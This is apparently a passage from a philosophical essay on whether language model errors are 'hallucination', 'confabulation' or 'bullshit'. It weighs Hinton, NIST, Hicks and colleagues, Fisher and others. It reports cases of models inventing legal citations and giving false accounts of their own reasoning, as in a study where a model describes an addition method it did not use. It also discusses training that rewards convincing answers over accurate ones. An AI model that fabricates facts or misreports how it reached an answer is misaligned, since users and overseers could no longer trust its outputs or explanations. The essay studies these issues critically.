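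Hinton has used the example of John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified under oath about Watergate without knowing that the conversations had been taped. As Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future* summarises the argument, Dean described meetings that never took place, with details that were plausible given what he knew. Human memory reconstructs events instead of retrieving stored files. It works from the changes that an event made to the connections between neurons, and everything the person has learned since influences the result. Hinton thinks that models do the same, and that there is no sharp line between recalling something and making it up.

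The point about reconstruction is fair, but the example supports it less well than he suggests. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the tapes in 1981 and found that Dean had often got particular conversations wrong but was broadly right about what the people around him were up to. His testimony was distorted, but it drew on things that had happened to him, so by Robins's definition he was misremembering, not confabulating. The docket number of *Varghese* had no such connection to anything real, because the case didn't exist.

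Hinton's other example is the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks who has said that models stitch together text they have read. Hinton replies that models store numerical weights and no text, so Marcus must be making up how they work, which is "a person doing confabulation". This usage stretches the word to cover any poorly supported opinion. Marcus retorted that he had never met a person who would invent, except as a joke, something as outlandish as the chatbot's claim that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He is probably right about healthy adults, who embellish their stories but seldom invent such details about strangers, though neurologists have met people who do.

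### NIST's definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary guidance many companies follow, adopted the word "confabulation" in July 2024. Its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, lists confabulation among the technology's risks and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. It adds that people colloquially call such content hallucinations or fabrications.

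NIST's definition keeps falsity and a confident manner, which a reader can check from the text and a reference book, and adds an effect on users. It doesn't mention memory, a gap, belief or sincerity. A repeated misconception counts as confabulation under this definition, though de Boer and colleagues leave it out. A made-up birthday that happens to be correct doesn't count, although it would under a definition like Robins's. Other technical definitions conflict with NIST's. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, for instance, reserves the word for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details.

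NIST defines "confabulation" for its own purposes, so the clinical disputes don't affect its use of the word. The choice is odd, though, because the profile notes a concern that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software, and then uses a term from neurology to mean confident error. A risk officer who has never heard the word will learn NIST's meaning easily, but a neurologist will have to set aside the usual one.

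### Are false outputs more like stories?

Most people who propose "confabulation" want a better name for a defect, but Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, think the behavior itself may have value. They redefine confabulation as a "latent narrative impulse", a tendency to arrange the available information into a consistent story even when there isn't enough of it. People use stories to make sense of events and to persuade one another, so if a model's false outputs are unusually story-like, removing them might remove something useful.

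To test this, Sui and colleagues needed a measure of *narrativity*, or how much a text resembles a story. They trained a language model on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories, and used the probability it gave to "story" as a score from 0 to 1. Given a random story and a random non-story from new posts, models of this kind would score the story higher about 84% of the time. The researchers then scored the replies in three collections of dialogue used to study hallucination.

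| Collection | False replies | Partly false | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

The false replies score highest for narrativity in every collection. Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to 43,842 replies, counting partly false ones as false. (They name only FaithDial and BEGIN here, but the number matches the total for all three collections.) Based on their coefficients, the predicted chance that a reply is false rises from about 59% at a narrativity of 0 to about 73% at 1.

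The origin of the replies weakens this evidence. People wrote the FaithDial replies, in conversations about Wikipedia topics, and annotators later marked which ones went beyond the source. BEGIN mixes human replies with the output of models such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. HaluEval is the only dataset in which a recent chatbot, ChatGPT, wrote all of the false replies, and the gap there is 0.017, about a tenth of the spread between individual replies. ChatGPT was also told to write plausible falsehoods, so its replies are more like fiction written on request than like a patient's confabulation.

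The comparison group is also a problem, because in FaithDial every reply without a "hallucination" label counts as truthful, including those that the annotators marked as generic or uncooperative. A reply like "I'm not sure about that" contains little narrative. Some of the difference may therefore come from how little content such replies have.

Sui and colleagues also found that replies with more narrativity tend to be more coherent, according to an automatic measure of coherence. With 65,287 observations the association is statistically significant, but the pseudo R² is only 0.004, so knowing how story-like a reply is barely helps predict how coherent it is. They don't claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they leave to later experiments the question of whether readers benefit from story-like falsehoods. In the data, ordinary chat replies that go beyond the source tend to read a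 little more like stories, including when people write them. This describes conversation fairly well, but it isn't evidence that language models have a narrative impulse.

### No past to remember

Pantsar and Fabry reject "confabulation" partly because specialists disagree about what it means, which is also why they reject "hallucination". They concede that a writer could avoid this problem by choosing the mnemonic definition, but they object that mnemonic confabulation happens when someone seems to remember an episode from their own life. As far as anyone knows, ChatGPT doesn't have experiences that it could later remember or misremember.

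Chatbots have changed a little since 2024. De Boer and colleagues note that newer ones can store some information about a user between conversations, but that the user controls this store and it isn't incorporated into a continuously updated model of the self, so it isn't a memory of a life. But a chatbot that makes up a legal citation wasn't asked about its life. It is more like a person who can't recall the capital of a country and gives a name anyway. Someone who uses "confabulation" metaphorically can map missing facts onto missing memories and leave out the personal past, as Pantsar and Fabry's own rules for metaphors permit. The objection works against a literal use of Robins's definition but is weaker against Edwards, who had said that the two systems work differently.

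Pantsar and Fabry also argue that people confabulate for a purpose. They do it among other people, mostly without realising, to make sense of themselves and what happens to them. The man on the ward, for example, may need to be someone who still goes to work. Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that a chatbot has any such need. This seems right, and it counts against Sui's narrative impulse, which attributes a similar drive to the model. But the need to make sense of oneself is part of a theory of why people confabulate, and none of the definitions above includes it.

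The resemblance is closer in what triggers confabulation. Leading questions make it more likely in people. De Boer and colleagues use the familiar example of witnesses to a car crash, who may "remember" broken glass after an interviewer asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. A prompt that assumes a falsehood, such as "Explain why vaccines cause autism", makes a false answer from a model more likely in a similar way. De Boer and colleagues also mention that many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, say two, and so do language models, though the man with the Ark was Noah. Schwartz's requests for more cases in support of his argument were leading questions too. De Boer and colleagues say that the likeness is in observable behaviour and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

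### Does the epistemic definition still need belief?

The epistemic definition avoids both of Pantsar and Fabry's objections because it requires neither a personal past nor a self in need of a story. Its central idea also applies fairly easily to models. The citation for *Varghese* was ill-grounded because no document supported it. The two real cases that Schwartz authenticated are harder to classify, because ChatGPT may have learned their details from documents, or it may have pieced them together and happened to get them right.

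Hirstein's other conditions are more demanding. The speaker has to make a claim, which ordinarily means being answerable for it. She has to be confident, but a model's fluent style may not reflect a high computed probability. She also should have known better. It is unclear what a model ought to know about its grounds for a claim, and the fault may be the developer's for not building a model that declines to answer. Most importantly, the speaker has to believe what she says.

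A writer could keep the epistemic definition but drop the requirement that the speaker believe the claim. The definition would then cover false or unsupported content in a confident tone, which is close to NIST's definition, but there would be no reason left to prefer "confabulation" to "error". The word is useful in a clinic because a nurse who hears it knows that the patient isn't lying. "Without intent to deceive" doesn't show that a chatbot is sincere, because the phrase is also true of a broken thermometer. It implies sincerity only when the speaker believes something.

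Another option is to follow Dennett and treat the model as if it had the belief, which works only if doing so predicts the model's behavior. Someone who believes that a case exists should give the same details on another day and rely on it when answering other questions. Robins's definition and Hirstein's both assume a stable state of mind behind the words, right or wrong. A model that gives three birthdays for one person in three tries behaves as if it had no belief about the date.

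A third option is to examine the model's internal activity. A confabulating patient doesn't notice the gap in their memory. Anthropic's findings on known and unknown names suggest that a model's internal activity differs when it lacks a fact. If so, the model contains a signal of the gap that its text doesn't reflect, which would be a different kind of failure from the patient's.

### Giving reasons

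The clearest examples of confabulation in people without memory loss are false accounts of why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment disguised as a consumer survey, in which passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using general ideas about why anyone would choose something, but feel as if they are looking inward.

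Split-brain patients do something similar. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to the left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right. From another set of pictures, he picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow scene, and he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

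*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, reports a parallel. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers think the model learned to add by being trained to predict sums correctly, and learned to explain addition from people's written explanations.

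This is the best case for "confabulation" as a word for something models do. The model did the sum one way and described another, and its description came from general knowledge of how people do sums, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers drew on general knowledge of stockings. NIST's profile includes this sort of output, since it warns of confabulated logic offered to justify a system's answer. But the evidence comes from one model, and the method approximates that model with a simpler one and recovers only part of the computation. The question "How did you get that?" is also slightly ambiguous, because a teacher who asks it usually wants to hear the school method.

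The addition study is harder to apply to *Varghese*, a made-up court case. In the study, the sum was correct and only the explanation was false. Researchers can compare such an explanation with what happened inside the model. A made-up case misdescribes the law reports, and the study doesn't show what the model represents about a case it never encountered. The study also doesn't settle the question of belief, because the shoppers were sincere and nobody has established that Claude was.

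The finding matters to anyone who asks a chatbot why it said something false. If Schwartz had asked ChatGPT why it invented *Varghese*, it would probably have given a plausible explanation, but he would have had little reason to believe it was the true one.

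## Can a language model bullshit in Frankfurt's sense?

A person who confabulates believes what they say, while a liar believes it is false. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt was interested in speakers who don't care whether what they say is true. His essay "On Bullshit" appeared in a journal in 1986 and as a short book in 2005, and most people who call language models bullshitters take the word from him.

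In Frankfurt's account, a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. For this reason, Frankfurt thought that bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who visits a town and says that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true (the town may just be rich in natural resources). He also doesn't care whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he is sincere.

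Frankfurt's best-known example comes from Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. While recovering from having her tonsils out, she told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt allows that Wittgenstein may have been joking, but treats the complaint as serious to see what it could mean. Pascal wasn't lying, since she had no contrary belief about injured dogs. Her fault, if she had one, was to offer a description without caring whether it was correct.

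Frankfurt's essay gives two conditions for bullshit. The negative condition is a lack of concern for the truth. The positive one is that the speaker misrepresents what he is up to by passing himself off as someone trying to tell the truth. Frankfurt calls this misrepresentation the bullshitter's only indispensable mark, but Pascal hardly fits it, since she wasn't trying to convince Wittgenstein that she had looked into the feelings of dogs. A machine could meet the negative condition much more easily than the positive one, so whether a language model can bullshit depends largely on whether the negative condition is enough.

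### Cohen's unclarifiable text

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in "Deeper into Bullshit" (2002) that Frankfurt had described only one kind of bullshit. Cohen was thinking of some French Marxists, who may have cared a great deal about the truth. He thought their texts were bullshit because they were *unclarifiable*, meaning that they were obscure and that any clear restatement would no longer be a version of the original. A reader can roughly test for this, without knowing the author's state of mind, by adding a "not" to a sentence and seeing whether it becomes less plausible.

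Frankfurt replied in the same volume. He accepted that Cohen's kind of text was bullshit, but thought indifference to truth was more dangerous, because civilised life depends on people respecting the difference between true and false.

Cohen's notion doesn't depend on the writer's state of mind, so it is easy to apply to software, but it doesn't fit the most common complaint about chatbots. *Varghese*, the court case that ChatGPT invented for the lawyer Steven Schwartz, was clear enough for Avianca's lawyers to look it up and fail to find it. Cohen's word better suits the vague, agreeable prose of many chatbot essays. *The BS-Meter* (2024) also examines the text itself. It uses ChatGPT to help train a detector of "sloppy" language, then looks for the same quality in human writing. If such a detector learns from ChatGPT's text, it measures how much other text resembles ChatGPT's, which doesn't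 establish whether that text is empty.

### The argument for soft bullshit

Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk on these debates, lists seven authors or pairs of authors who had called ChatGPT or similar models bullshitters by 2023. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" in December 2022, about a week after its release, and Bergstrom and Ogbunu used Frankfurt's idea in their 2023 Undark essay. Not everyone used the word in Frankfurt's sense. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Fisher quotes, said in 2022 that he meant it technically, but explained it as convincing-sounding nonsense with no truth in it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshit can be sensible and even true.

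In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, turned the remark into an argument in "ChatGPT Is Bullshit". They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is *hard bullshit* if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and *soft bullshit* otherwise. Pascal's remark is soft bullshit. They think much advertising is too. For example, the people who advertised cigarettes with pictures of cowboys weren't pretending to believe that smokers are brave.

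Their case that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit can be set out in five steps:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
3. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, and its designers aimed at convincing, human-like text and not at accuracy. So it still doesn't intend to convey truths.
4. A speaker who doesn't intend to convey truths is indifferent to the truth of what it says.
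5. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it says, and its output is bullshit.

The fourth step is false as it stands, because liars don't intend to convey truths either, and they are not indifferent to the truth. Hicks and colleagues need to add that ChatGPT doesn't intend to hide the truth. This follows if ChatGPT has no intentions, but if it has some, they need evidence about what those intentions are.

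Their evidence is that language models are designed to compute a likely continuation of a text. They admit that true sentences are probably likelier continuations than false ones, so a model will do better than chance. But they reply that a human bullshitter can also do better than chance, since a little truth makes bullshit more convincing. This is a fair answer for pretraining. In post-training, however, developers also reward a model for answers that they have checked. They spend a good deal of effort on accuracy, so it is hard to describe the system as designed without regard to it.

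Hicks and colleagues also consider the objection that a rock doesn't care about the truth either, yet it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, and that this text is new, whereas a book only contains text. ChatGPT also seems to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. Most philosophers agree that its sentences usually mean something, and its designers built it to write convincingly, which isn't true of a pen or a dictionary. These differences explain why people are tempted to use the word for ChatGPT and not for rocks. But they are differences in what the two produce, and they don't show that ChatGPT's lack of concern for the truth differs in kind from a rock's.

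The conclusion covers everything ChatGPT writes, and Hicks and colleagues say in their Scientific American article that the model is bullshitting even when it says true things. On this view, its citation of *Varghese* is bullshit, and so are its citations of the two real cases that Schwartz managed to authenticate. This is consistent with Frankfurt, for whom bullshit depends on how a statement comes about, and it is a sensible warning that one right answer doesn't guarantee the next. But it also means that "bullshit" can't replace "hallucination" as a name for false output, because a lawyer who wants to say which of eight citations are wrong still needs another word.

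The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* argues that this breadth is a reason to prefer the term, since "bullshit" doesn't imply that a false answer departs from how the model normally works. But a false answer still departs from what developers train chatbots to do.

### Having no attitude and not caring

"Indifferent" may apply only to things of a kind that normally cares, as "blind" applies only to creatures of a kind that normally sees. We don't call a stone blind, though it can't see. Similarly, a juror who doesn't care whether the defendant is guilty is indifferent to the question, but her chair isn't, though it doesn't care either.

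Fisher points out that someone could insist that bullshitting requires a positive attitude of indifference to the truth. If it does, having no attitude toward the truth isn't enough to make a speaker indifferent. But she grants Hicks and colleagues their reading for the sake of argument. According to Wyatt, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) make the related argument that a human bullshitter doesn't care about the truth of some claims but is capable of caring, and that it is highly contentious whether a language model is.

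Frankfurt's wording gives some support to both sides. "Lack of concern" and "pays no attention" describe an absence, and something without a mind can lack concern. But in the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, he adds that the bullshitter's speech isn't merely impulsive. A motive guides and controls it, and this motive has nothing to do with how things truly are. So even when Frankfurt describes bullshit as a lack of concern, he seems to have in mind someone who wants something else, such as votes or a reputation for cleverness.

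Frankfurt's discussion of bull sessions also suggests that bullshit requires pretence. In a bull session, people try out opinions on subjects such as religion or sex, with the shared understanding that nobody has to mean what they say. They aren't much concerned with whether each remark is true. Frankfurt still distinguishes this from bullshit, and the obvious reason is that nobody is pretending. Soft bullshit, which doesn't require pretence, may therefore be a useful category, but it is quite different from Frankfurt's.

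Indifference can also be understood as a property of a process rather than an attitude. A process is indifferent to truth if it would have produced the same statement whether or not the statement was true. Researchers can test a model for this kind of indifference, for instance by checking whether its internal activity distinguishes true sentences from false ones. But this reading makes indifference an empirical question, so Hicks and colleagues could no longer infer it from the premise that ChatGPT has no mind.

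### Does soft bullshit need a speaker?

Soft bullshit doesn't require an intention to deceive, but its definition still refers to an utterance and a speaker. Wyatt points out that "utterance" must mean something like assertion. Questions aren't true or false, so someone who asks one isn't concerned with whether it is true, but that doesn't make the question bullshit. An assertion presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it.

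Fisher argues that this leaves the difficulty unresolved. On the standard view, a speaker says something only if they have the right kind of intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may form the word "hi", but neither tells anyone anything. If a model has no intentions, then on this view it says nothing, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Later philosophers have defined bullshit differently, for example as speaking without adequate evidence or with too little concern for the audience, but Fisher notes that these definitions also assume that bullshitters have mental states.

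The argument by cases from Hicks and colleagues therefore has a problem in each case. Soft bullshit requires a speaker with no concern for truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it trivially lacks that concern, but it is hard to see how it can be a speaker. If it has intentions, it can be a speaker, but someone has to show that none of them concern the truth.

They have a partial answer, because what someone says sometimes depends more on the conventional meaning of their words than on what they meant. So a chatbot that outputs "The capital of France is Paris" has, by that standard, said that Paris is the capital of France. They also mention Fintan Mallory's fictionalism, the view that people can usefully talk as if a chatbot's sentences expressed claims even if they don't. In their Scientific American article, they grant that ChatGPT's having a conversation with us may itself be a bit of a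 pretence. But if the chatbot is only pretending to speak in this sense, its bullshit would seem to be a pretence too, and the claim that it bullshits would then be a metaphor.

Pantsar and Fabry reject it as a metaphor too. They object that Hicks and colleagues describe ChatGPT as "engaged in the business of" producing utterances, when software isn't engaged in anything the way people are, and that the definition of soft bullshit includes an agenda, which ChatGPT lacks. The first objection reads too much into a phrase. One reply to the second is that soft bullshit requires only the *absence* of an intention to mislead about an agenda, and something with no agenda can meet that requirement. The requirement that bullshit have a speaker is harder to explain away.

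### The argument for hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues are less confident that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead. They suggest two ways ChatGPT could have such an intention.

The first is through its function. Hicks and colleagues compare training to artificial selection, in which breeders keep the plants or animals with the traits they want. Some philosophers of mind think that selection can give a thing a purpose. On this view, a heart is for pumping because pumping helped earlier hearts to survive. Training might give ChatGPT something like a purpose in the same way. Hicks and colleagues take this purpose to be imitating human speech, so that ChatGPT presents itself as a normal conversational partner with beliefs and intentions. That misrepresents its enterprise, as Frankfurt's positive condition requires.

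It isn't clear that training selects for passing as a person. *The BS-Meter* raises the question of whether ChatGPT has a body and quotes its reply that, as a large language model, it doesn't have a physical one. If the system's purpose were to pass for a person, that answer would work against it. Fluent text may still lead readers to imagine a mind behind it, but this could be a side effect of making the text useful.

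The second way uses Dennett's intentional stance. Hicks and colleagues argue that anyone who credits ChatGPT with a desire to tell the truth will predict its behavior badly. Anyone who thinks it hallucinates will try to correct its inputs, for example by connecting it to a database, and they report that this had not worked well. They argue that someone who treats it as trying to pass for a person will better anticipate its mistakes.

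Their evidence is from 2023, when connecting ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha improved its answers to simple questions only moderately. The prediction is also not specific enough. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France and then for the birthday of an obscure chemist. A person who wanted to seem knowledgeable might answer both, and so might an honest person with a poor sense of what they know. To tell these apart, we would need cases where the answer that sounds most convincing is wrong.

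Pantsar and Fabry object that the definition of hard bullshit requires the speaker to *have* an intention, while the intentional stance shows only that people can usefully *ascribe* one. They think Hicks and colleagues also change the subject when they fall back on the intentions of whoever designed the software. ChatGPT's developers might intend to deceive people about what it is, though Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that they do. Even if the developers did, the deception would be theirs and would not explain the chatbot's mistakes.

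How serious the first charge is depends on one's view of intentions. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in those terms, so on his view, if ascribing an intention to a model predicts its behavior well enough, the model has that intention. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about hard bullshit depends on controversial views about the mind. But they give readers who don't share Dennett's view no reason to accept that conclusion, and even those who do share it should want better predictions first.

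### Models that can bullshit but need not

Fisher wants to keep some form of the comparison. She proposes a notion of *mindless bullshitting*, which is issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether that content is true or false. It requires no attitudes and no speaker. A short story that a chatbot writes on request doesn't count, because it is neither true nor false in the relevant way. A chatbot's answer to a question about the capital of France does count if no procedure for checking the answer constrains the output.

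In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT set it at a country event in the summer of 1992, and added that onlookers laughed and Major smiled good-naturedly as he climbed out, soaked. When she repeated the prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of the incident. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, although she adds that other users were still getting false accounts. One changed answer can't show that ChatGPT checks its answers, since sampling alone can make a model answer the same prompt differently.

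Fisher mainly describes what such a procedure could look like. Software could compare a draft with reference texts before releasing it, and remove or flag anything doubtful. It could also send a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, which computes the answer from their coordinates, or retrieve a passage from an outside source and return that instead of new text. Fisher says the model stops bullshitting in all these cases. This holds even if the answer is false or the sources are poor, because people who rely on poor evidence aren't bullshitting either. A model that checked its drafts and released only the false ones would be doing something closer to lying.

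Hicks and colleagues had earlier argued that a model that consults a database writes its query by the same process as the rest of its text, and uses the reply to make that text more convincing. They judge whether an output is bullshit by the purpose of the whole system, while Fisher looks at whether anything checked the particular answer. Her approach is easier to apply because an engineer can find out whether a retrieval step ran.

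But Fisher's definition is strict when applied to ordinary speech. People who say that Paris is the capital of France usually remember it without checking first. If remembering counts as taking account of the truth, a model that has learned the fact from thousands of documents may do something comparable without a separate check. Otherwise, much honest human conversation is mindless bullshitting. Fisher leaves open whether her definition should apply to people at all.

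### Judging the output

Gunkel and Coghlan agree that models sometimes produce bullshit. Their main proposal, which follows Cohen, is to identify it by flaws in the output, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic, shallowness and false profundity, rather than by how the text was produced. Wyatt lists three advantages of this approach. It can explain how a model produces bullshit even when developers have tuned it for accuracy, so that the model isn't wholly indifferent to truth. It doesn't compare the model to a human bullshitter, and it counts only some outputs as bullshit.

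Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth, and it lists five that don't exist. In the other, he asks Claude to review a draft paper as a hard-headed referee would, and it finds real flaws that he had missed. Hicks and colleagues' view implies that both answers are bullshit, but most people would call only the first one bullshit.

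Gunkel and Coghlan don't give a detailed definition of bullshit, so Wyatt adapts one from the philosopher Florian Cova (2024). Cova imagines a tourist in Nice who points at a menu and learns that the dish is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. He orders it and gets sardines in oil. The name tracks the truth, since an experienced diner could work out what was coming, but it makes the dish sound much more interesting than it is. For Cova, an assertion is bullshit if it appears to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find the contribution much less interesting. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

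Wyatt's simpler definition is too broad. It counts a successful lie as bullshit, and also a careful chemist's report of a measurement that is wrong because of a faulty instrument, since the report doesn't help. Frankfurt introduced the notion to separate bullshit from lies and honest mistakes, and a definition that includes all three describes little more than useless statements. Wyatt's definition also still refers to assertions that someone *offers*, so it hasn't entirely removed the speaker.

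His account of the activity is more promising. He suggests that something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not, and that whether a model does so depends on the context. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles and trained to answer every question. If someone asks it when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born, it is disposed to produce bullshit. A model that was trained on plenty of early American history and answers only when it has the information is not disposed to do so. On this account, "bullshitter" describes a model together with a type of question, much as Kalai and colleagues' theory gives different error rates for spelling and birthdays.

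### Motives, compasses and functions

Daniel Tigard (2025) also returns to Frankfurt and argues that critics have been too quick to conclude that language models bullshit. Routledge (2025) thinks that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan do not fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, he tries to show that the Frankfurtian critique has implausible implications even if one accepts its framework. ("Botshit" is some academics' nickname for chatbot text in student work.)

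*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) gives a short version of the case. It argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth because he is after something else, and that without this ulterior motive there is nothing to condemn. A person rehearsing a script or singing a song is indifferent to the truth of the words but is hardly bullshitting. These are good examples, but they may not show that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. Actors and singers aren't asserting anything, which would explain why they aren't bullshitting, whatever their motives. The examples therefore support Fisher's worry about speakers at least as well.

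Routledge also compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north. A model likewise responds only to patterns in text, but the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Routledge concludes that calling such a system indifferent to truth is misleading. He adds that how well it tracks the truth depends on its training data and fine-tuning.

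Hicks and colleagues could answer that a system can track the truth without caring about it, as a compass does. But if "indifferent" means only that the system doesn't care, calling a model indifferent doesn't explain why anyone should distrust its output, since a compass is indifferent too. A compass next to a large magnet still gives a reading, but the reading has nothing to do with north. Similarly, a model's answer about Shakespeare may well depend on the facts while its answer about *Varghese* doesn't, which is a reason not to give one verdict for all its output.

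In the longer paper, Routledge draws on theories of function, which are relevant to the premise that ChatGPT's function is to sound human. For Larry Wright (1973), a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why it is there. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (2010) connect the functions of artefacts to plans for using them, which designers develop and pass on to users. On Wright's theory, a chatbot's function depends on why people keep it running, and part of the reason is that it is often right. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, its function is tied to the uses its developers recommend, which include looking things up. Neither theory makes producing human-like text a chatbot's only function, although both allow that it may perform its other functions badly.

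### Whose bullshit is it?

Unlike "hallucination" and "confabulation", "bullshit" implies that the speaker is at fault. If the model isn't a proper speaker, the fault must lie with someone else or with no one. Hicks and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT is at least a *bullshit machine*, and that the bullshitter is the person who uses it. Their example is a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is true. The student cares somewhat about its content, since an off-topic essay would not get a good mark, but only wants the marker to believe that an attentive person wrote it.

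This fits Frankfurt's positive condition better than anything the model does, and it doesn't require a theory of machine minds. It doesn't describe every user, though. Schwartz, for example, wanted real cases, and at first he was the audience for the false statements.

Jimmy Licon (2025) suggests that a model can inherit bullshit from the people whose writing it learns from. Frankfurt held that bullshit remains bullshit when someone repeats it, if the person who first said it didn't care whether it was true. A model that repeats an advertiser's empty claim about a face cream is therefore passing on bullshit in this strict sense, regardless of what, if anything, it intends. But inheritance can't explain *Varghese*, because nobody had written about that case before ChatGPT did.

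Hicks told Times Higher Education that he also hoped the word "bullshit" would discourage students from relying on the software, and that students who turn to it probably understand things better than they think. Routledge believes the word does harm because it encourages universities to ban chatbots, which he considers a losing battle, or to design assessments around them. He argues that the consensus among education researchers is to teach students to question the output instead. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% the year before.

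These figures show that the word didn't keep students away, but they don't show that it made matters worse. A teacher can also call ChatGPT a bullshitter without having to ban it. *Don't Be Sorry, Just Declare It* (Cao, 2025) uses Frankfurt to present ChatGPT as the master bullshit artist of our time, and offers principles for students who want to use it ethically and declare that use.

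## Are language models indifferent to truth?

If indifference to truth is a property of a process, researchers can test a language model for it, but they first have to decide which process to examine. Suppose a shop pays its staff for every fridge they sell, whatever they tell the customers. A salesman there may not know which fridges are noisy, or he may know and still call every fridge quiet. A language model could be indifferent to truth in three similar ways. It shows *indifference in the objective* if its training doesn't reward truth. It shows *indifference in the representation* if nothing inside it distinguishes true statements from false ones. It shows *indifference in the output* if something inside it does distinguish them but doesn't govern what it writes.

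None of these implies the others, since the salesman may know his stock and describe it honestly even if nobody pays him to. Hicks and colleagues based their case for soft bullshit mainly on ChatGPT's design, which concerns its objective. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer has more reason to ask about the model's output.

### What training rewards

Ethan Landes argues in his University of Kent article that language models are indifferent to truth. He says that when ChatGPT names the capital of Canada, rightly or wrongly, it has only computed which words are likely to come next, so "There's nothing there to do the caring." This accurately describes the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for fitting its training documents whether or not they are true.

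Post-training adds other rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model generates several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and developers adjust the model towards the answers with higher ratings. A second model usually learns to predict the ratings, so that people don't have to rate every answer. Truth affects this reward only when raters notice it and care about it. A rater who doesn't know when an obscure chemist was born may well prefer a precise date to "I don't know". *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, regardless of their accuracy, has the functional profile of bullshit. That description fits RLHF when raters can't check what they read, but much less well when they can.

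Developers can also check a model's answers and reward the correct ones, for example by comparing its answer to a mathematical problem with a known solution or by running the code it writes. The objective then includes truth, or at least correctness. But the check usually covers only the final answer, not every statement leading up to it, and most questions about history or case law can't be checked so easily. Rewarding only right answers also encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue about tests.

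A model may track the truth even if its training objective doesn't reward truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) call it a philosophical mistake to infer how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and people track the truth about many things as a by-product. Likewise, a model that has to predict the next word of an atlas will do better if it represents where cities are. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the inference that models don't represent the world because they learn to predict words. Neither argument shows that models do track the truth. Researchers have to look inside them to find out whether they do.

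### Reading truth from activations

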